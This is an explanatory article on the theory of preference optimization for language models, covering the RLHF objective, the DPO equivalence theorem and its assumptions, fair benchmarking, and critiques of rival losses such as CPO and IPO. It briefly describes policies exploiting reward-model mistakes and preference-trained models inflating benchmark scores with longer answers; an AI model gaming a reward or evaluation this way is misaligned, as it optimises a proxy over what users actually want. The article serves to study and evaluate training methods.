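# Optimality proofs in preference optimization: what they establish and how their claims have held up

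## What does an optimality proof in a preference optimization paper claim?

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers usually use it late in training, once a model can follow instructions, to shape qualities such as tone and helpfulness that are hard to write down as rules. Researchers have proposed many training objectives, and a paper that introduces a new one often supports it with a theorem. The theorem may show that the best possible solution to the objective is the right model, or that the method would recover people's true preferences given enough data. The value of such a result depends on its assumptions, which nearly all of these papers state within the same framework.

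### Preference pairs and the two-stage pipeline

The data consist of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One system answered Jacob Zuma. Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The pair records only which answer won, not whether the name or the added caution decided it, or how close the choice was. Developers collect comparisons anyway because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

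Papers in this field treat the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training starts from a fixed model, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and researchers measure how much the policy changes from it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way of using preference pairs. As Lambert explains in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers first train a model to answer questions by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. This fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference policy. The next two stages give the "two-stage" pipeline its name. In the first, developers use the preference pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives any response to any prompt a single number. In the second, the policy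 generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to raise the scores.

Fitting a reward model requires some rule that connects scores to choices, since annotators supply only the choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. It makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference between two rewards:

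$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference in reward, so a reward model that scored every answer 100 points higher would fit the same data equally well. Pairwise data can therefore determine differences in reward but not absolute rewards.

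### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Training on reward alone tends to drive the policy toward responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which gives the RLHF objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

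The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

This maximisation problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in an appendix and credit to earlier work. Fix a prompt $x$ and define a candidate policy

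$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the candidate:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression in place of the reward in the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and for the single prompt the objective becomes

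$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. The other term is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

A small case makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses and beta is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
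|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.47 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 3.14$, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fifth. Response A keeps 43% of the probability although C has twice its reward, because the reference policy gave A a higher probability than C. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. The reference policy scores 0.90 and the optimum 1.14. With beta at 10, the optimum is close to the reference, at about (0.50, 0.27, 0.22), while with beta at 0.1 nearly all the probability goes to C.

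The derivation lets $\pi$ range over every possible distribution. Researchers call this idealised class of policies tabular, because it is like a table with a separately adjustable entry for every response. For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is also a sum over every text the model could produce, which takes a lot of computation even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which rearranges the closed form so that $Z(x)$ cancels, then fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. Methods that do this are called direct alignment methods, and many of them modify DPO's loss.

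### Four kinds of guarantee

A global optimality theorem identifies the policy that minimises a population loss, which is the loss averaged over the true data distribution rather than a finite sample. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves one for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO. The theorem assumes that the data source and the reference policy can produce the same set of responses. Among policies with that same set, the IPO population loss then has only one local minimum, which is also the global minimum and is the policy IPO aims for. The proof treats the logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities of the responses, as free variables. The loss is then a convex quadratic that is flat in only one direction, adding the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change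 the policy.

Consistency means that minimising the loss on ever more data recovers the intended target. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that any predictor which minimises DPO's logistic loss over the whole population agrees with human choices as often as any predictor could. They present this as a standard result about logistic loss. It covers arbitrary functions of a prompt and two responses, a much wider class than the score differences DPO can produce. They also proved that accuracy falls below its maximum by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. This bound is weak unless the loss is very close to its minimum, because an excess of 0.02 still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points.

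Invariance means that a stated change to the rewards or the data leaves the optimum unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward does not change the optimal policy of the RLHF objective. In the table above, for example, adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies every entry in the fourth column and their total by $e^5$, so the shares stay the same.

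Convergence and sample-complexity bounds describe when a method approaches the optimum and how much data it needs to do so. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) credits Zhao and colleagues with showing that, when learning from a fixed dataset, on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples are enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable score, provided that the data cover the optimal policy. Halving the permitted error therefore roughly doubles the data required. Such a bound omits the constant of proportionality, so it can't be used to calculate how many annotators to hire.

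### Between the theorem and the trained model

A mathematician can check any of these results without looking at a language model. Whether a trained model has the proven property is a separate question, and there are five points at which a result can fail to apply to the model.

The Bradley-Terry model restricts the form preferences can take. Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the model, they must choose A over C 88% of the time, because reward differences add up. If the real figure is 75%, no set of rewards fits, even though the annotators rank the three responses in a consistent order. Wills and colleagues showed that enlarging the model does not fix this kind of mismatch.

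Real language models are also far from tabular. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a model has many fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so training cannot set each probability independently. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF requires realizability, the assumption that the model can represent the optimal policy exactly. Gopalan and colleagues found that when this assumption fails, the policy that minimises the DPO loss can depend on how often annotators compared each pair of responses, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

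Another condition is coverage, the degree to which the training data include the responses that candidate policies would produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and similar methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, need strict coverage to guarantee convergence to the optimal policy. No candidate policy may give any response more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. For reinforcement learning, which samples fresh responses during training, the paper shows that it is enough for this limit to hold for policies near the reference.

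A proof that locates the minimum of a loss does not show that training will reach it. In the IPO proof, the loss is a convex quadratic function of the logits, but engineers adjust network weights, which affect the logits in complicated ways, and they stop after a limited number of passes through a finite dataset. Lambert quotes the developers of Olmo 3, a family of language models, as saying that they ran each stage of this late training several times with different learning rates because the theory was not developed enough to make the experiments unnecessary. If every run ended at the same optimum, the learning rate would not affect the finished model.

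Finally, a policy could reach the exact optimum of its objective and still give poor answers because, as Lambert stresses, the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. Wills and colleagues similarly warn that their accuracy measure counts a success whenever training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, even though both probabilities may fall. Benchmarks have the same weakness. According to Lambert, preference-trained models so often scored higher by giving longer answers that AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge answers, now corrects for length.

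### What would count as a fair test

Because so many gaps remain, the claim that a new loss works better than an old one has to rest on training runs, and published comparisons have not always been reliable. Lambert recalls many papers after DPO appeared that reported remarkable benchmark scores but saw little adoption. His examples include an April 2024 paper in which a 7-billion-parameter model outscored far larger GPT-4-class systems on AlpacaEval.

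Unequal tuning alone can make one method look better than another. Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings such as beta and the learning rate that engineers choose before a run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving each algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, which need not mean identical settings. It also recommends reporting the range searched for each algorithm, the number of trials and the metric used to pick the winner.

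Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) offer a good model of such a test in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained eight direct alignment methods devised by other researchers, using the same two steps of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each. For their 8-billion-parameter model, they also compared the average of each method's three best settings, so that the ranking would not depend on one lucky configuration. One of the methods, ASFT, originally had no beta. Adding and tuning one raised its win rate on a Reddit summarisation task by 43 percentage points, a larger effect than most papers claim for a new loss. Many previously reported advantages disappeared under the shared protocol.

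Even when two methods are tuned equally well, chance affects their scores. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples, can produce noticeably different models. Evaluation adds more noise because models sample their answers. Lambert gives figures from the Olmo 3 team, who tested 14 models three times each. Repeat scores for the same model had a standard deviation of 1.24 points on a version of AlpacaEval and 0.22 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. If two methods were equally good and each was evaluated once, the gap between their AlpacaEval scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.75 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better.

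Repeating the evaluation reduces that error, but measuring how much the models themselves vary requires more training runs with new seeds. A fair report gives the average over several seeds for every method. Lambert advises developers preparing a model for release to look for their best run, and they have good reason to keep it. But comparing methods by their best runs favours whichever method had more runs.

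It also matters who tests the method. Its inventors know it best and have an incentive to keep adjusting it until it wins, while the baseline may get whatever settings its original paper listed. In an independent replication, people who did not devise the method train models with it, choose the settings for it and its competitors, and publish the results whether or not they favor the method. Retesting the inventors' finished model is a weaker check. It can expose a faulty evaluation, but the model still reflects the inventors' data, tuning and choice of seed.

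## What exactly does the DPO equivalence theorem establish?

The theorem that researchers usually cite for the equivalence of DPO and RLHF shows that policies can express every reward function, up to differences that do not affect preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model. One needs several further assumptions to conclude that DPO's one simple loss on preference pairs gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning. DPO became popular partly because researchers believed the two methods were equivalent.

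### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with the earlier formula for a reward in terms of its optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is too costly to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only reward differences. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ becomes

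$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

This equation describes the optimal policy, which nobody has yet. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and fit it by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the parameters that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Write $\hat r(y)$ for the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ evaluated at response $y$. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the recorded comparisons then gives a loss to minimise:

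$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the loss that developers use to train a reward model, with the reward model's score replaced by the implicit reward.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The step's size depends on a weight equal to the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is one half. The weight shrinks as the policy fits the pair better. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

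### The two lemmas and Theorem 1

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities. Lemma 2, the invariance result from the previous section, states that they also have the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective. Preference data therefore cannot distinguish between equivalent rewards, but finding the optimal policy does not require distinguishing between them.

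By Theorem 1, every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof starts with any reward $r$ in the class and its optimal policy $\pi_r$, then subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from $r$. That term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the first equation above it equals $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

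A further proposition shows that each class has only one such member. If two policies had equivalent implicit rewards, one policy's probabilities would equal the other's multiplied by a factor that depends only on the prompt. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the factor must be one and the two policies are identical.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, $\log Z$ is 1.14, and subtracting it from the three rewards gives implicit rewards of −0.14, −1.14 and 0.86. The gaps between the rewards have not changed. Multiplying each response's reference probability by the exponential of its implicit reward gives the optimal policy without normalization, because the products already add up to one.

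The main text of the paper states the theorem "under mild assumptions", which the appendix lists. Beta must be positive, and the reference policy must give every response a probability above zero. If a response had a reference probability of zero, its log ratio would be undefined, and the RLHF optimum would never produce it, however high its reward. Language models normally meet the second condition because their output layer gives every token some probability, though the probability of a good response can be very small.

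The theorem also allows $\pi$ to be any distribution, and it covers finite rewards. If every annotator would always choose the same response from a pair, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, which no finite reward function can produce.

### From expressing a reward to learning it

Theorem 1 involves no dataset, loss or training procedure. The broader reading began with Rafailov and colleagues, who wrote in their introduction that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". Later papers turned this claim into a theorem about optimal policies. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) and *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) report in nearly identical sentences that the DPO and RLHF objectives have the same optimal policy "under mild assumptions". In the original paper, that phrase belongs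 to Theorem 1, where it means little more than that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

The broader claim is true under more assumptions, and its proof is short. Suppose annotators compare two responses to a prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$, and most prefer $y_w$. Suppose also that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of $\Delta r$, so they choose $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta r)$. In the population, some records mark $y_w$ as chosen and the rest mark $y_l$. The average DPO loss over all records is lowest when the policy's predicted probability of choosing $y_w$ equals the true one, which happens when the gap in implicit reward equals $\Delta r$.

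Now write $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x)$ for a policy's log-ratio, which is positive when the policy gives $y_w$ the higher probability. The condition for the minimum becomes

$$\delta_\pi = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

The closed form of the RLHF optimum gives the same equation. With enough comparisons, these equations determine the ratio between any two response probabilities, and therefore the whole policy, because the probabilities add up to one.

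| Assumption | Why the argument needs it |
|---|---|
| Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards | There is a reward gap for DPO to recover |
| The loss averages over the true choice probabilities | The minimum falls at the true gap |
| Comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses | The pairwise equations determine the whole policy |
| The policy class contains the RLHF optimum | One policy can satisfy all the equations |
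| Training reaches the minimum of the DPO loss | The trained policy is the one in the equations |
| The RLHF run uses the true reward, the same beta and the same reference policy, and maximises its objective exactly | RLHF ends at that policy too |

Several of these are demanding, since real models have limited capacity and real datasets compare only a few of the possible responses.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove a version that compares DPO with the two-stage pipeline instead of with an RLHF run that uses the true reward. They assume that the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent exactly the same functions. Both methods then maximise the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so they learn the same reward and the same policy. This holds even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people incorrectly,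 in which case both methods learn the same wrong reward.

The DPO loss is the same whether the derivation treats the whole response as one action, as the original does, or treats each token as a separate action, as reinforcement learning for language models usually does. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) redid the derivation token by token. The total reward of a response becomes the sum of its tokens' implicit rewards plus a value that depends only on the prompt. That value cancels between the two responses, just as $Z(x)$ did.

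The assumption about true choice probabilities is a bigger problem. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) reports that the vast majority of available datasets either used a single rater or published only aggregated preferences. For a prompt with one pair and one "hard" label, which records only which response was preferred, the DPO loss is 0.31 when the gap in implicit reward is 1, 0.007 when it is 5 and 0.00005 when it is 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no finite optimum.

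The Bradley-Terry model has a finite, unique maximum likelihood estimate only if one can get from any item to any other by following arrows drawn from the winner to the loser of each comparison. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) credits this rule, known since 1957, to Ford. A single label gives only one arrow, with no path back to the winner. Rafailov and colleagues claim consistency for DPO "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution" and cite Bong and Rinaldo's *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021). Bong and Rinaldo stress that the estimate may not exist even when the comparisons connect all the items.

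Hard labels affect RLHF in the same way if its reward model is trained on them. That model minimises the same logistic loss, so its reward gap also grows without limit unless something else restrains it. In practice, shared parameters and early stopping restrain the gap in both methods, but not necessarily by the same amount.

### Does the optimum have to agree with the annotators?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that the original derivation hides one more assumption. According to their main theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum itself gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. Since the optimum has a log-ratio of $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$, this requires

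$$\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

The condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response so strongly that the KL penalty outweighs the reward. In that case, Yang and colleagues argue, RLHF still optimizes its stated trade-off, while DPO optimizes only for improvement over the reference. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} < \delta_\pi < 0$. These policies weaken the reference's preference for the rejected response, which lowers the DPO loss, but they still give that response the higher probability.

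We can check the theorem with a small example. Suppose there are only two responses, $y_w$ with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0. Let beta be 1 and the reference log-ratio −3, which violates the condition. Annotators then prefer $y_w$ 73% of the time.

| Policy's log-ratio | Probability of $y_w$ | RLHF objective | DPO loss, population | DPO loss if $y_w$ always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
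| −3 (reference) | 5% | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.36 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.93 | 1.09 | 0.02 |

The RLHF objective is highest at a log-ratio of −2, and the population DPO loss is lowest there too. Both methods therefore give $y_w$ a probability of 12%, although most annotators prefer it. The equivalence still holds even though the condition has failed, because both methods have the same optimal policy.

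This is because substituting the closed form into the Bradley-Terry model is an identity, which holds whatever the sign of the log-ratio. The RLHF optimum in this example also lies in the undesirable solution space, between −3 and 0. This happens whenever the optimum favours the rejected response and the reward gap is positive, so we can't tell a DPO policy from an RLHF one by whether it lies in that space.

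The error is in the half of the proof meant to show that the methods diverge. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, shift a little probability from $y_l$ to $y_w$ and calculate that the DPO loss falls. Their calculation includes only records in which $y_w$ won, but in the population $y_l$ won in 27% of the records for this pair. For a small shift, the loss on those records rises by as much as it falls on the others, so the RLHF optimum remains the minimum.

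The calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition has failed. Its result depends on the reward gap, beta and the size of the shift, but not on the reference log-ratio. If the calculation were valid, the methods would diverge even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

The inequality is still correct as the answer to a different question, which is when the optimum that DPO and RLHF share will rank a pair as people do. Chen and colleagues had already answered it in 2024. They showed that perfect optimisation of either objective gives

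$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the proportion of raters who prefer $y_w$. The optimum ranks the pair correctly when the right-hand side exceeds one. Taking logarithms turns this into the inequality of Yang and colleagues, since $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$ is the Bradley-Terry reward gap. In the example, the reference ratio of 0.050 times 2.72 gives 0.14.

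How often the shared optimum gets the order wrong depends heavily on beta and on the data. Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal accuracy for four openly available models on the AlpacaFarm validation set. Across a range of beta values, each model's median was between 93% and 99%, and its minimum was between 67% and 91%. These figures may be too high, because the formula gives an infinite ratio, and therefore a correct ranking, wherever all the raters agreed.

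Yang and colleagues found a much higher failure rate. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and beta at 0.1, their condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The average reward gap divided by beta was only 0.20, which implies a gap of 0.02. In the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time with that gap, so the rewards were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. But even a 73% preference would shift the log-ratio by only 10, and the reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47. The shared optimum would therefore keep many pairs in the wrong order on data like these, even with better-scaled rewards.

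It is less clear how much harm this does. The probability of a whole response shrinks with every token, so a good long answer can easily have a lower probability than a poor short one. Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

### The case for the condition: hard labels and weak gradients

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution holds whatever the sign of the log-ratio, but they reply that the objectives still differ because the DPO loss always falls as the log-ratio rises. Their description fits hard labels, as in the last column of the table above. If $y_w$ wins in every record, the DPO optimum is at infinity while the RLHF optimum stays at −2. Since most pairs in real datasets have only one label, the hard-label case is closer to ordinary practice than the population loss is.

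The reply identifies a real limit of the equivalence, but its condition does not mark where that limit lies. If the reference log-ratio in the example is +3 instead of −3, the condition holds and the RLHF optimum is at 4, yet the DPO loss on hard labels still has no minimum. The comparison is also uneven, because RLHF gets the true reward while DPO gets only the labels. A reward model trained on the same labels would also have an ever-growing reward gap. As Chen and colleagues point out, one rater's choice does not make it certain what people prefer, and a better estimate of the true proportion is needed.

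Hard labels also push DPO toward the annotators' ranking, which is the opposite of the failure that worries Yang and colleagues. They argue that weak gradients could leave a policy stuck in the wrong order. The weight on each pair is $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, which they describe as small when the reference strongly favours the rejected response. But at the start of training the weight is one half for every pair, and it shrinks as the policy improves. In the example it falls to 0.27 at a log-ratio of −2 and to 0.05 at zero, where the order would flip. With beta at 0.1 and a reference log-ratio of −47, one standard deviation below zero in their data, it would be about 0.009 when the policy reached zero.

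By then the gradient is about 50 times smaller than at the start, so training could well end before such a pair changes order. This is their best argument, but it concerns how far a finite training run gets and does not show that DPO has a different objective.

In Appendix F, Yang and colleagues concede that when the condition fails, RLHF also ends with a policy that prefers the rejected response, but they regard this as the correct result of a stated trade-off. They argue that developers using RLHF can diagnose the problem and then lower beta or improve the reward model, whereas the DPO loss curve gives no sign that anything is wrong. They have a point about monitoring, since the DPO loss measures gains relative to the reference, and a developer who cares about the actual order of the two responses has to check it separately. But lowering beta works for DPO as well. With beta at 0.25, the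 population optimum of both methods in the example moves from −2 to +1.

### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO). They add a bonus to the RLHF objective, $\gamma$ times the average log-ratio over the preference pairs, which rewards the policy for favouring chosen responses. After replacing some unknown optimal probabilities with reference probabilities, they arrive at the DPO loss with a margin $m$ subtracted inside the logistic function:

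$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}}) - m\big), \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives DPO. Otherwise the population optimum moves up by $m/\beta$, and a large enough $\gamma$ is guaranteed to make the log-ratio positive for every pair in the dataset. In the two-response example, any $\gamma$ above 0.09 is enough. This guarantee rests on the same population argument that makes DPO match RLHF. CPO therefore replaces the RLHF optimum by design, rather than repairing a broken equivalence. The new optimum is a policy that agrees more often with the annotators' ranking, which may be a worthwhile aim in itself.

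The formula for the margin is hard to apply literally to long text. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a probability of about $10^{-22}$. With $\gamma$ at 0.25, the value in the main experiments, the margin would exceed $10^{21}$, far beyond any log-ratio a model could reach. The trained version presumably rescales the probabilities. The paper's bound on the error from using reference probabilities also requires $\gamma$ to be below about 0.02 when $\beta$ is 0.1, whatever the reference policy.

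In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO, whose loss uses no reference policy. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, CPO scored 32.6%, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%, but the 90% confidence intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap. The chosen $\gamma$ was also the best of seven values tried on AlpacaEval 2, one of the two benchmarks in the main comparison.

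The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy. They fine-tuned it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained with DPO or CPO on the rest. DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. A margin evidently helps when the reference is poor. But the experiment didn't include RLHF runs from the same damaged references, which would be needed to show that DPO and RLHF diverge. The KL penalty would have held an RLHF policy close to the same poor starting point.

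## What did the rival losses prove in order to claim an advantage over DPO?

Most losses proposed as replacements for DPO came with a theorem about the policy that minimises the new loss. Some of these theorems establish a difference from DPO, but others establish a property that DPO also has. None shows that a trained language model will give better answers. The evidence for that claim comes from experiments, usually run by the researchers who proposed the loss.

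Many of the losses depend on the same quantity as DPO's, $h = \delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is how far training has moved a pair's log-ratio from the reference policy's. DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. If a proportion $p$ of annotators prefer $y_w$, the loss's expected value is lowest at $h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The papers use different letters for the strength of the pull toward the reference policy, but $\beta$ is used here for all of them.

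### IPO and near-certain preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted to know what happens to DPO when nearly everyone prefers the same response. They first wrote down a broader objective, Ψ-PO:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'|x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. The optimum is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(g(y)/\beta)$ divided by a constant, where $g(y)$ is the average of $\Psi(P(y\succ y'|x))$ over $y'$ drawn from $\mu$. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds function and the Bradley-Terry model holds, $g$ equals the reward minus a constant, so the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. IPO uses $\Psi(q)=q$, which makes $g$ the average win rate of $y$ against responses from $\mu$, so $g$ cannot exceed one, whereas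 log-odds have no upper limit.

Suppose a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under both the reference policy and $\mu$. The table gives the probability of $y_w$ at each method's optimum.

| Annotators who prefer $y_w$ | Log-odds | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 62% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 99.9% | 62% | 94% |
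| 100% | infinite | 100% | 62% | 94% |

The log-odds triple between the first row and the third, so a developer who wanted to keep DPO at 90% would have to multiply beta by 3.1. Raising beta still works at 99.9%, where a beta of 5 would bring the policy down to 80%, but at 100% no value of beta has any effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe this as the KL penalty weakening as preferences become more deterministic, although strictly the penalty stays the same and the reward outgrows it. IPO's win-rate gap rises only from 0.4 to 0.5 over the whole table. The last column uses a smaller beta so that both methods start at 90%, since equal values of beta do not mean equal regularisation.

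Labels can be nearly unanimous even when people are not. If 80% of people prefer $y_w$, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and DPO will then fit the preference as if it were certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularise their reward models, which keeps the models from reaching the infinite rewards needed to fit such labels exactly.

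They also object to using log-odds as a goal. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. But if the Bradley-Terry rewards are real, the response that wins 99.9% of the time is much better, and DPO should favour it strongly. IPO pursues a different goal, and its theorem does not show that it reaches DPO's goal more reliably.

In practice IPO minimises a squared loss on the labelled pairs:

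$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The exact equation for the optimum involves win rates against $\mu$, which nobody observes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that individual labels can replace these win rates without changing the optimum if both responses in a pair are independent draws from $\mu$. Every record then has the same target, and when records disagree, the resulting policy is a compromise between them.

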